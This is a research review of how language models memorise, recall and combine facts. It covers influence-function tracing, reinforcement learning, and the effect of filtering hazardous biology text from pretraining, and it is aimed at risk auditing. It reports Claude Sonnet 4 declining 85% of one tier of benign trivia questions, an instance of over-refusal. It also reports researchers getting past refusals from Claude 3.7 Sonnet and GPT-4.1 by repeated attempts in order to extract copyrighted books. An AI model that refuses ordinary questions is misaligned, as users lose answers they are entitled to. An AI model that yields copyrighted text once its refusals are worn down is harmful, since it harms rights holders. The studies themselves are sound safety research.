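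*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has the broadest evidence on frontier models. It uses about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on subjects that include the founding years of minor institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose about 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size. Among models released between September 2023 and June 2026, later ones did not score measurably better than earlier ones of the same size. Small models became much better at reasoning over that period, but they do not seem to have become better at recalling obscure facts.

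In the rarest tier, the best models answered between 22% and 28% of the questions, though lucky guesses and a few easy questions misplaced in this tier account for some of that. In the tier above it, GPT-5.5 answered 67% and GPT-5 answered 44%. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and concluded that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that the largest model it tested has very roughly 5 trillion parameters. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't refute the older forecast, but far smaller models than it called for already recall many obscure facts.

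The test counts a refusal as a failure, so scores for cautious models are lower bounds on what they know. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and scored 21.5 points higher overall.

This evidence about frequency is indirect, because nobody outside the companies can count how often a fact appears in their training data. The tiers also depend on which of six reference models answered each question correctly, so they partly measure how hard a question is for models rather than how rare the fact is in text. The study used measures of fame as a substitute for frequency. On average, 7% of models recognised a computer scientist with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 59% for one with at least 10,000. But citation measures explained only about a third of the variation in recognition. Models recognised people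 whose names were attached to widely used software far more often than their citations would predict.

Fame also helps with some facts more than others. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Similarly, a corpus may mention a well-known substance often but almost never state a particular property of it. The auditor therefore has to count statements of the property, which is much harder than counting names.

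### A fact in a handful of papers

If a laboratory finding appears in five specialist papers and training passes over each paper once, the model gets about five exposures to it. The small models in the controlled experiments needed hundreds of exposures to learn most of what they were taught, so a small open-weight model will probably fail to recall the finding. The largest models may well recall some findings of this kind, but an auditor cannot reliably predict which ones from the evidence so far.

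Five papers can also produce many more than five exposures. Reviews, theses and news stories may restate the finding in words that the search missed. Gu and colleagues note that developers rephrase knowledge-dense text several times because models learn little from a single pass. If a developer included 20 versions of each paper, the five papers would supply 100 exposures, and the varied wording might also improve recall. Facts that appear often in natural text are usually worded in varied ways too, so the studies that count names cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

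A low count of a fact in the training data is fair evidence that a small model cannot recall it, provided the auditor knows how often the developer repeated or rephrased each source. The count is weaker evidence for a frontier model, and asking the model directly takes less work and is more informative, as long as the model does not refuse to answer.

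## Can a model memorise something and still be unable to use it?

A language model can continue a passage from its training data word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, a model completes the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, but cannot name it when asked which city he was born in. A model can also state a fact correctly without being able to reproduce any of the documents it learned the fact from. Researchers therefore measure copying and recall with different tests.

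### Copying text word for word

The standard test of verbatim memorisation comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* counts as memorised with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs exactly *s* when prompted with a *k*-token string that directly precedes *s* in the training data. The model always picks the most probable next token, so its output is not random. Carlini and colleagues required an exact match for 50 tokens, or about 25 words in their data.

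"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested the GPT-Neo family, whose models have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on passages from their training corpus, the Pile. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that a model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. The models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and reproduced more as the number of repeats grew. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450 tokens for the largest model. These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. The paper estimates that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

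Good guessing explains little of this. A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the passages, while GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on different data, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

A model reproduces some memorised text only when the prompt already contains a long stretch of the original, so an evaluator without the training data will probably miss it. A malicious user would probably miss it too, because they would need to have much of the document already.

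Average rates also hide very large differences between documents. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. At closely spaced points throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact next 50 tokens, and counted anything above 0.1% as memorised. This threshold is demanding because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations exceeded the threshold.

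Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. With a stricter threshold of 1%, memorised passages covered 91% of the *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in Pythia 12B, although all three had trained on it. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, the figure was below 0.4% in all three. A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a particular model can reproduce it.

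Commercial models can also copy whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and it took 258 attempts to get past the refusals for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 figure doesn't show how much of the book the model had memorised, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the team's experiments on books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text.

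Tests that require an exact match can miss text that a model has memorised with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

### What models retain from scientific papers

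Famous novels are poor stand-ins for specialist papers, because the web contains so many copies and quotations of the novels. The evidence on scientific text is thinner and mostly concerns details about papers, not their full wording. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) tested how accurately a model could reproduce papers' bibliographic records. It used each paper's citation count as a proxy for how often the record appears in the training data. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. The model learned titles and first authors earliest, needed far more repetition to learn journal names and numerical details, and had learned almost nothing about publication years.

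A test of Claude Opus 4.7 points the same way. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports asking the model whether it recalled each of 180 papers and, if so, how large the paper's main effect was. The model said it recalled 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.2 of the published value on a standard scale, Cohen's *d*. A model's report of what it remembers is weak evidence, and this test covered only one number per paper. Still, both results suggest that a model can recognise a paper without being able to supply its measurements, and laboratory work often depends on such measurements.

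### Facts that a model stores but cannot extract

Nobody can easily tell whether a commercial model answers a question by drawing on an article or because its training data included the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li removed this uncertainty in 2023 by training small models from scratch on invented biographies, of the kind they later used to measure storage. The biographies covered 100,000 people in six sentences each, with one personal detail per sentence. After training the models on all the biographies, they fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, whom the models had read about only in the biographies.

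When each person had one biography in a fixed wording, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. None of the fine-tuning settings the team tried solved the problem, but varying the text did.

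| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to identify a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single wording of each biography, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding sentences together, so the person's name alone did not retrieve it. With varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier identified nearly all six details as soon as the model had read the person's name.

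This failure is probably milder in models trained on web text. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even when each biography had only one wording. Including several differently worded biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one. Web corpora contain many questions and answers, and many varied biographies. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 recent models and found no significant difference in performance between questions that followed the wording of the source and natural rephrasings.

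A finding that appears in a single specialist paper is closer to the case where a model sees a fact in only one wording. An auditor who treats five identical copies of that paper as equivalent to five independent descriptions of the finding could badly misjudge which model will be able to answer questions about it.

### Comparing and reversing stored facts

A model that can state a fact can't necessarily do anything else with it. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could state nearly everyone's birth date and subject, and trained them to answer questions that required one further step. One question was whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After training on examples about 10,000 people, the models were right 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 94% of the time if they wrote down the month first. Another task was to rank two people's subjects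 on an arbitrary scale of 100 values. After training on examples involving 50,000 people, the models were right 54% of the time when they answered immediately and 99.6% of the time when they wrote down the subjects first. Practice with written steps hardly improved their immediate answers.

GPT-4 had a similar problem. It gave the correct birth dates for people in the team's sample of Wikipedia biographies 99% of the time. But when it had to answer immediately which of two people was born first, it was right for 71% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950 and 52% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that larger models might not overcome this limit.

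Newer models have largely overcome the inability to use memorised facts for some simple operations. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models to add two numbers recalled from memory, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which a composer died, without first writing out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%.

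Reversing a fact is harder. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that always put the person's name first, then asked them to name the person from a set of details. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the models had seen five shuffled wordings of each biography, and improved only when the training text gave some details before the name. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%.

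Berglund and colleagues independently found the same failure and called it the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails on "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the names does not always give a true statement. The proper test uses the inverse relation. For example, a model that learns that Anna is Peter's mother should be able to say whose child Peter is.

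One explanation is that training a model to predict the next token in a sentence where A comes before B teaches it to produce B after A, but not A after B. For a simplified model, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training only on forward statements leaves the weights that would store the reverse at zero. Some other methods train models to fill in words hidden throughout a sentence, which improves reversal. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that these models appear to store the two directions as separate entries, and succeed only if training has made them predict A as well as B.

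The gap is much smaller in frontier models, perhaps because the web states many facts in both directions. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had encoded. Without reasoning first, it recalled 83% when asked in the order of the source and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning cut the difference from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the weakness is in producing the answer rather than recognising it.

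### Combining two facts

Many useful answers require a model to connect two facts it learned from different documents. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", it has to recall who Russ's spouse is and then where that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

A model can answer a multi-step question about real facts correctly without combining those facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" only because her name and the country often appear together. The team therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

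Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the spouses and birthplaces of fictional characters, with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data included two-hop questions, which require combining both facts, along with their answers, to teach the models the task. On the remaining couples, the models answered questions about the single facts correctly and usually combined them if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

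The same models could combine two new facts immediately if both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when combining an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that learned in fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The complete failure therefore applies to combining facts fine-tuned in separate documents, and doesn't reliably predict how well models combine facts learned in pretraining.

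Part of the difficulty may come from the order of a model's internal steps. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced the models to store the facts in the right order, but this didn't help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small models trained on artificial facts. Their models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step in some training example, but consistently failed if they had seen that fact only on its own, even though they could still state it.

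Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the model's layers divided the work. For a single fact, the lower layers found the answer, and the upper layers only learned to convert it into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for that fact. Running the input through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, but the model had only eight layers and was trained on artificial symbols, so the result supports few conclusions about frontier models.

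Greenblatt's results show that large models have improved at two-hop questions about real facts. He required the models to answer immediately, and he combined unrelated facts in each question to make shortcuts difficult. For example, he asked for the Nobel laureate in a year determined by an element's atomic number.

| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
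| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four facts. A meaningless string of numbers after the question gave the two newer models extra processing time. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that some of its answers used hidden steps. Progress has been uneven, as Claude Opus 4 did better on this test than the later Opus 4.5.

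Small models struggle even when the prompt supplies every fact. In later work, Allen-Zhu pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". Most did no better than the 33% expected from guessing when they had to give Bob's birth year without writing out steps. The best reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. These models had no fine-tuning for reasoning, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill.

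### Encoded facts that frontier models fail to recall

Scaling has improved how well models store facts more than how well they recall them. In a test by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts but failed to recall 11–12% of them, even after reasoning.

Rare facts account for a disproportionate share of these failures. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it immediately recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 83% and 96%. So frontier models still recall rare facts less often than popular ones, though in this test the gap seems to come more from trouble retrieving rare facts than from failure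 to store them.

It is surprising that reasoning helps, because each question asks for a single fact and needs no deduction. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored, since it helped with a much larger share of encoded facts than of facts the models had not encoded. Reasoning could also help by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. They rejected this as the main explanation for models trained to reason, because those models answered the same question more consistently when they reasoned. Their conclusion is plausible, but they inferred storage from the models' answers and did not examine their parameters.

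Newer models are much better at reversing facts and at combining two of them, and written reasoning removes most of the remaining difficulty. They still recall rare facts poorly, but a longer prompt or more reasoning can bring out a fact that a quick question misses. Developers should therefore not treat poor recall as a safeguard, whether it arises by accident or through unlearning.

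## Which training data do skills and reasoning come from?

Answering where a poet was born requires a fact that some document states, while calculating the slope of a line requires a method. A document that teaches the method may share no names or numbers with the question, so searching the corpus for words from the question could miss it. Researchers therefore start from the model's answer and estimate how much each training document contributed to it.

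### Estimating a document's influence

Deleting documents and retraining the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did, is too expensive to repeat for each of several million documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate how a model's output would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this formula:

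I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a training document, θ is the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) is the model's loss on x. The function f(θ) is the output the researchers want to explain, in this case the log-probability of the model's answer. The gradient, ∇, is the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases, and the raised T arranges the numbers so that the product is a single score. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction.

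The formula reads from right to left. It starts with the push that the document gives to each parameter, with a minus sign because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates where the parameters would settle, since they move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇f then gives the change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

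The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have 49 quintillion entries, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent. Even with this approximation, ranking a whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining.

### Answers for facts, methods for mathematics

The team studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations, which the models could usually solve by writing out the steps.

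For each question, the team searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model, in pieces spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. The sample did contain some of these answers, and a partial search found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents.

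The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents contained a short JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole corpus. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely.

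The same documents also tended to matter for many calculation questions of the same kind. If a document raised the probability of the answer to one slope question, it usually did so for slope questions with different numbers, since a page that explains slopes can help with any pair of points. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. A page about Mount Everest, for example, is of little use for questions about other mountains. Some of the overlap among calculation questions came from the way the models laid out their steps, but control questions that looked alike and needed no calculation mostly did not show it.

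### How closely a model follows phrase counts

To study the same question, Wang and colleagues paired short phrases from test questions with phrases of similar meaning from the answers, such as a phrase and its translation. They counted the documents in the Pile that contained both phrases and divided by the count for the question phrase. This gives a rough probability that the answer phrase accompanies the question phrase in the training data.

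The team compared these probabilities with those that Pythia models, trained on the Pile, gave to the same answer phrases, and measured memorisation as the rank correlation between the two sets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models also produced more translations containing phrase pairs that never appear together in a Pile document.

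Translation scores, however, were higher for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill from this text without copying its statistics. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little skill to explain.

Even answering trivia questions involves more than following phrase statistics. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked a similar correlation through the training of Pythia models. The correlation peaked and levelled off while the models' accuracy on TriviaQA was still improving.

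### How reliable the tracing is

Ruis and colleagues examined about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, and did not examine the fine-tuning data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. The team considers this unlikely, since the answers in the sample did not rank highly in influence and a model should hardly need rare documents to multiply small numbers. This argument is convincing for school arithmetic, but less so for a specialist problem that only a few documents discuss.

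Later tests give more reason for caution about influence functions. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods' estimates with the results of retraining GPT-2 400 times on a small dataset. EK-FAC scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the true effects, while MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of training, reached 0.98. But MAGIC needs the model's intermediate states, so outsiders who have only the finished model cannot use it to study pretraining.

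Influence functions often fail to find the source of a fact, too. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both names in a fact, then examined the facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present. On average, at most 35% of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest for these facts contained both names. For a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one name.

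Part of the contrast between facts and reasoning may come from the attribution method. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and invented sorting rules, so they knew which documents taught each one. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents for a fact when there was one document per fact, and 45% when there were 50. For the rules, no gradient-based method found more than 32%, partly because the standard loss gives almost no weight to words the model already predicts confidently. Correcting this and scoring each document by its most influential words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

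Ruis and colleagues did not have this correction, so they may have missed influential documents that contained the answers to reasoning questions. Their evidence about methods is stronger, because a noisy ranking can easily miss an answer but is unlikely to place slope formulas near the top of 5 million documents by chance for one question after another.

Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to biology, a subject closer to concerns about misuse. They took a 7-billion-parameter model from O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments and trained it further on 130 million tokens, mostly proxy biology text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest influence scores raised the model's loss on WMDP biology questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. Attribution can therefore identify text that matters for specialist knowledge, at least in a fairly small dataset. However,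 WMDP tests knowledge, and none of these studies traced the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work.

### Practice that no document records

Models also acquire skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and the program checks each result, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that succeeded. The developer doesn't need to supply worked solutions, so a method the model discovers may not appear in any document. Researchers disagree about how often models discover new methods rather than become more reliable at what they could already do.

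To tell the two apart, many studies use a score called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. On this view, if the original model can solve a problem given enough attempts, reinforcement learning did not create the ability.

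Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The team read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast, did let it solve problems it could not solve before.

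Reinforcement learning might be limited in this way because the model needs successful attempts to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves provides none.

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) also supports the sceptics. The researchers taught three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles, one by working forwards from the start, one by working backwards from the result, and one by working either way at random. All three scored about 80% on easy puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder ones, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The model trained on both methods learned which to use for each puzzle and scored at least 95%. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

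In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could apply individual functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning enabled it to apply combinations of functions it had not seen, including longer ones than it had practised, but ordinary next-token training on the same data did not.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce methods absent from the pretraining data. The researchers generated all the pretraining data themselves, and their model learned to shorten strings of letters by replacing one group of letters at a time. The harder test problems needed more single replacements than would fit in an answer. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each.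 After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several replacements into one valid step, which the pretraining data had never shown. The researchers found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, simplified logic circuits.

### Where the two sides differ

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has several independent steps, and reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 95%. The table shows the chance of completing the whole task.

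| Steps in the task | One attempt, before | At least one success in 1,024 attempts, before | One attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | nearly 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36% |

Although the model has learned no new step, in a test with 1,024 attempts the five-step task would count as an old ability and the twenty-step task as a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at parts it can already solve. For risk assessment, the result matters more than the cause. One correct plan among a thousand is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it, so a rise in the single-attempt success rate from 0.1% to 60% would give that person a new ability in practice.

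The difficulty of the practice problems also explains some of the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Further practice on those problems made the models more reliable but did not increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, let them solve more problems of that length and longer.

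The same team varied how much of the pretraining data used one particular setting for the word problems, and included only the simplest problems in that setting. When the setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting after reinforcement learning. A small share of simple problems can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. But 1% of this corpus was about 100 million tokens, and much larger models may need a different share.

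The problems a model practises on also affect which skills it gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but still failed most problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising the skills separately may not be enough for the combined task.

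These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce methods that no training document contains, but that it does so by combining parts the model already has. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial puzzles. Yue and colleagues studied the training methods of early 2025, and they suggest that more training and longer interactions with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

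### What a list of hazardous documents leaves out

A list of the hazardous documents in a corpus is a better guide to the facts a model can recall than to its ability to troubleshoot, plan or write code. If the findings on slopes carry over to laboratory work, a model could learn to diagnose a failed experiment from thousands of harmless texts about finding faults in software, machines and ordinary experiments. None of those texts would be on the list, and removing them all would make the model much less useful.

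The list of training documents still matters for skilled work, because a good plan can fail for lack of one specialist fact. But missing documents are weak evidence that a model lacks the general skills to use such a fact once it has it. Models can also get both facts and methods after training. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that several open-weight models did better at mathematics, science and coding when a search tool gave them relevant procedures from earlier solutions.

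A list of the hazardous documents in a model's training data is probably least informative about computer attacks. A program can immediately check whether code works, so developers can give models a lot of programming practice, and much of that skill may transfer to attacks. This kind of practice is harder to provide in biology because laboratory experiments take time and materials, although models can still practise on written questions with known answers. An auditor predicting a model's coding ability may therefore learn more from the problems it practised on than from the hazardous documents.

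## What can language models still do when hazardous text is filtered out?

If models learn facts from specialist documents and general methods from everything else, removing the hazardous documents should remove facts but leave most skills. Between August 2025 and July 2026, four research teams tested this by training models with and without text on a chosen subject. All four found that filtering made models worse at that subject and did little damage to their other abilities. Yet a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff says the company investigated filtering out text on chemical and biological weapons and decided against it.

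### Why train a matched pair?

An auditor who searches one corpus and tests one model can't tell how the model would have done without the hazardous documents, because it might have learned the same answers from other text or worked them out. Comparing finished models, such as gpt-oss and o4-mini, doesn't settle this either, because they differ in too many ways. In a matched pair, both models have the same design and train on the same amount of text, but only one model's text is filtered. If their scores differ by more than two training runs on the same data normally would, the filter caused the difference.

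Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text might do slightly worse at everything, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of training text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text. Kyle O'Brien later said that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

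A matched pair measures the effect of one filter, so the result also reflects any hazardous text the filter missed. It also requires pretraining at least one additional model, which is expensive. The three teams that reported model sizes all used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

### A small drop from a low score

Chen and colleagues filtered text about CBRN weapons with their small fine-tuned classifier, the one that had worked better in practice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the resulting models only as medium-sized. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a reduction of 33%. They calculate this from the points each model scored above the 25% expected from guessing:

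(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The last row of the table includes the usual correction for guessing.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Percentage points above chance | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Share of answers known, if the rest were random guesses | 11.6% | 7.7% |

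The unfiltered model could answer only about one question in nine without guessing, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The filter clearly had an effect, but the result is weak evidence about a model that can answer most of the questions. Filtering might remove much more of such a model's knowledge, or the model might learn enough from the documents that the filter missed.

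Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not fall significantly at this threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, and scores appeared to rise at some thresholds and fall at others.

### When the longest answer is usually right

A flaw in the public WMDP questions complicates all of these comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the biology questions. Someone who followed this rule and knew no biology would appear to know 28% of the answers after the correction for guessing. The team trained its own unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on this test, a threshold only four points higher than the longest-answer score.

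Filtering out biology doesn't stop a model from picking up cues such as answer length, so this flaw tends to make filters look weaker than they are. A model with no hazardous knowledge could still score 46% by exploiting answer length. Chen and colleagues' models scored well below that, so they can't have exploited it fully, but weaker cues may have contributed. For example, if cues had given each model two points, the filter would have removed 43% of the real knowledge rather than 33%.

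O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected tests. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. The second test, with 1,076 questions, presents each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options. The software measures how well the model predicts each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the best-predicted answer as the model's choice. The team left out questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Guessing would still score about 25%.

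Scores on even these tests may reflect something other than knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to protect the models further. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Since false papers should not teach correct answers, the team suspects that training on text that resembles biology papers made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. A rise of a few points on WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything dangerous.

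### Removing one document in twelve

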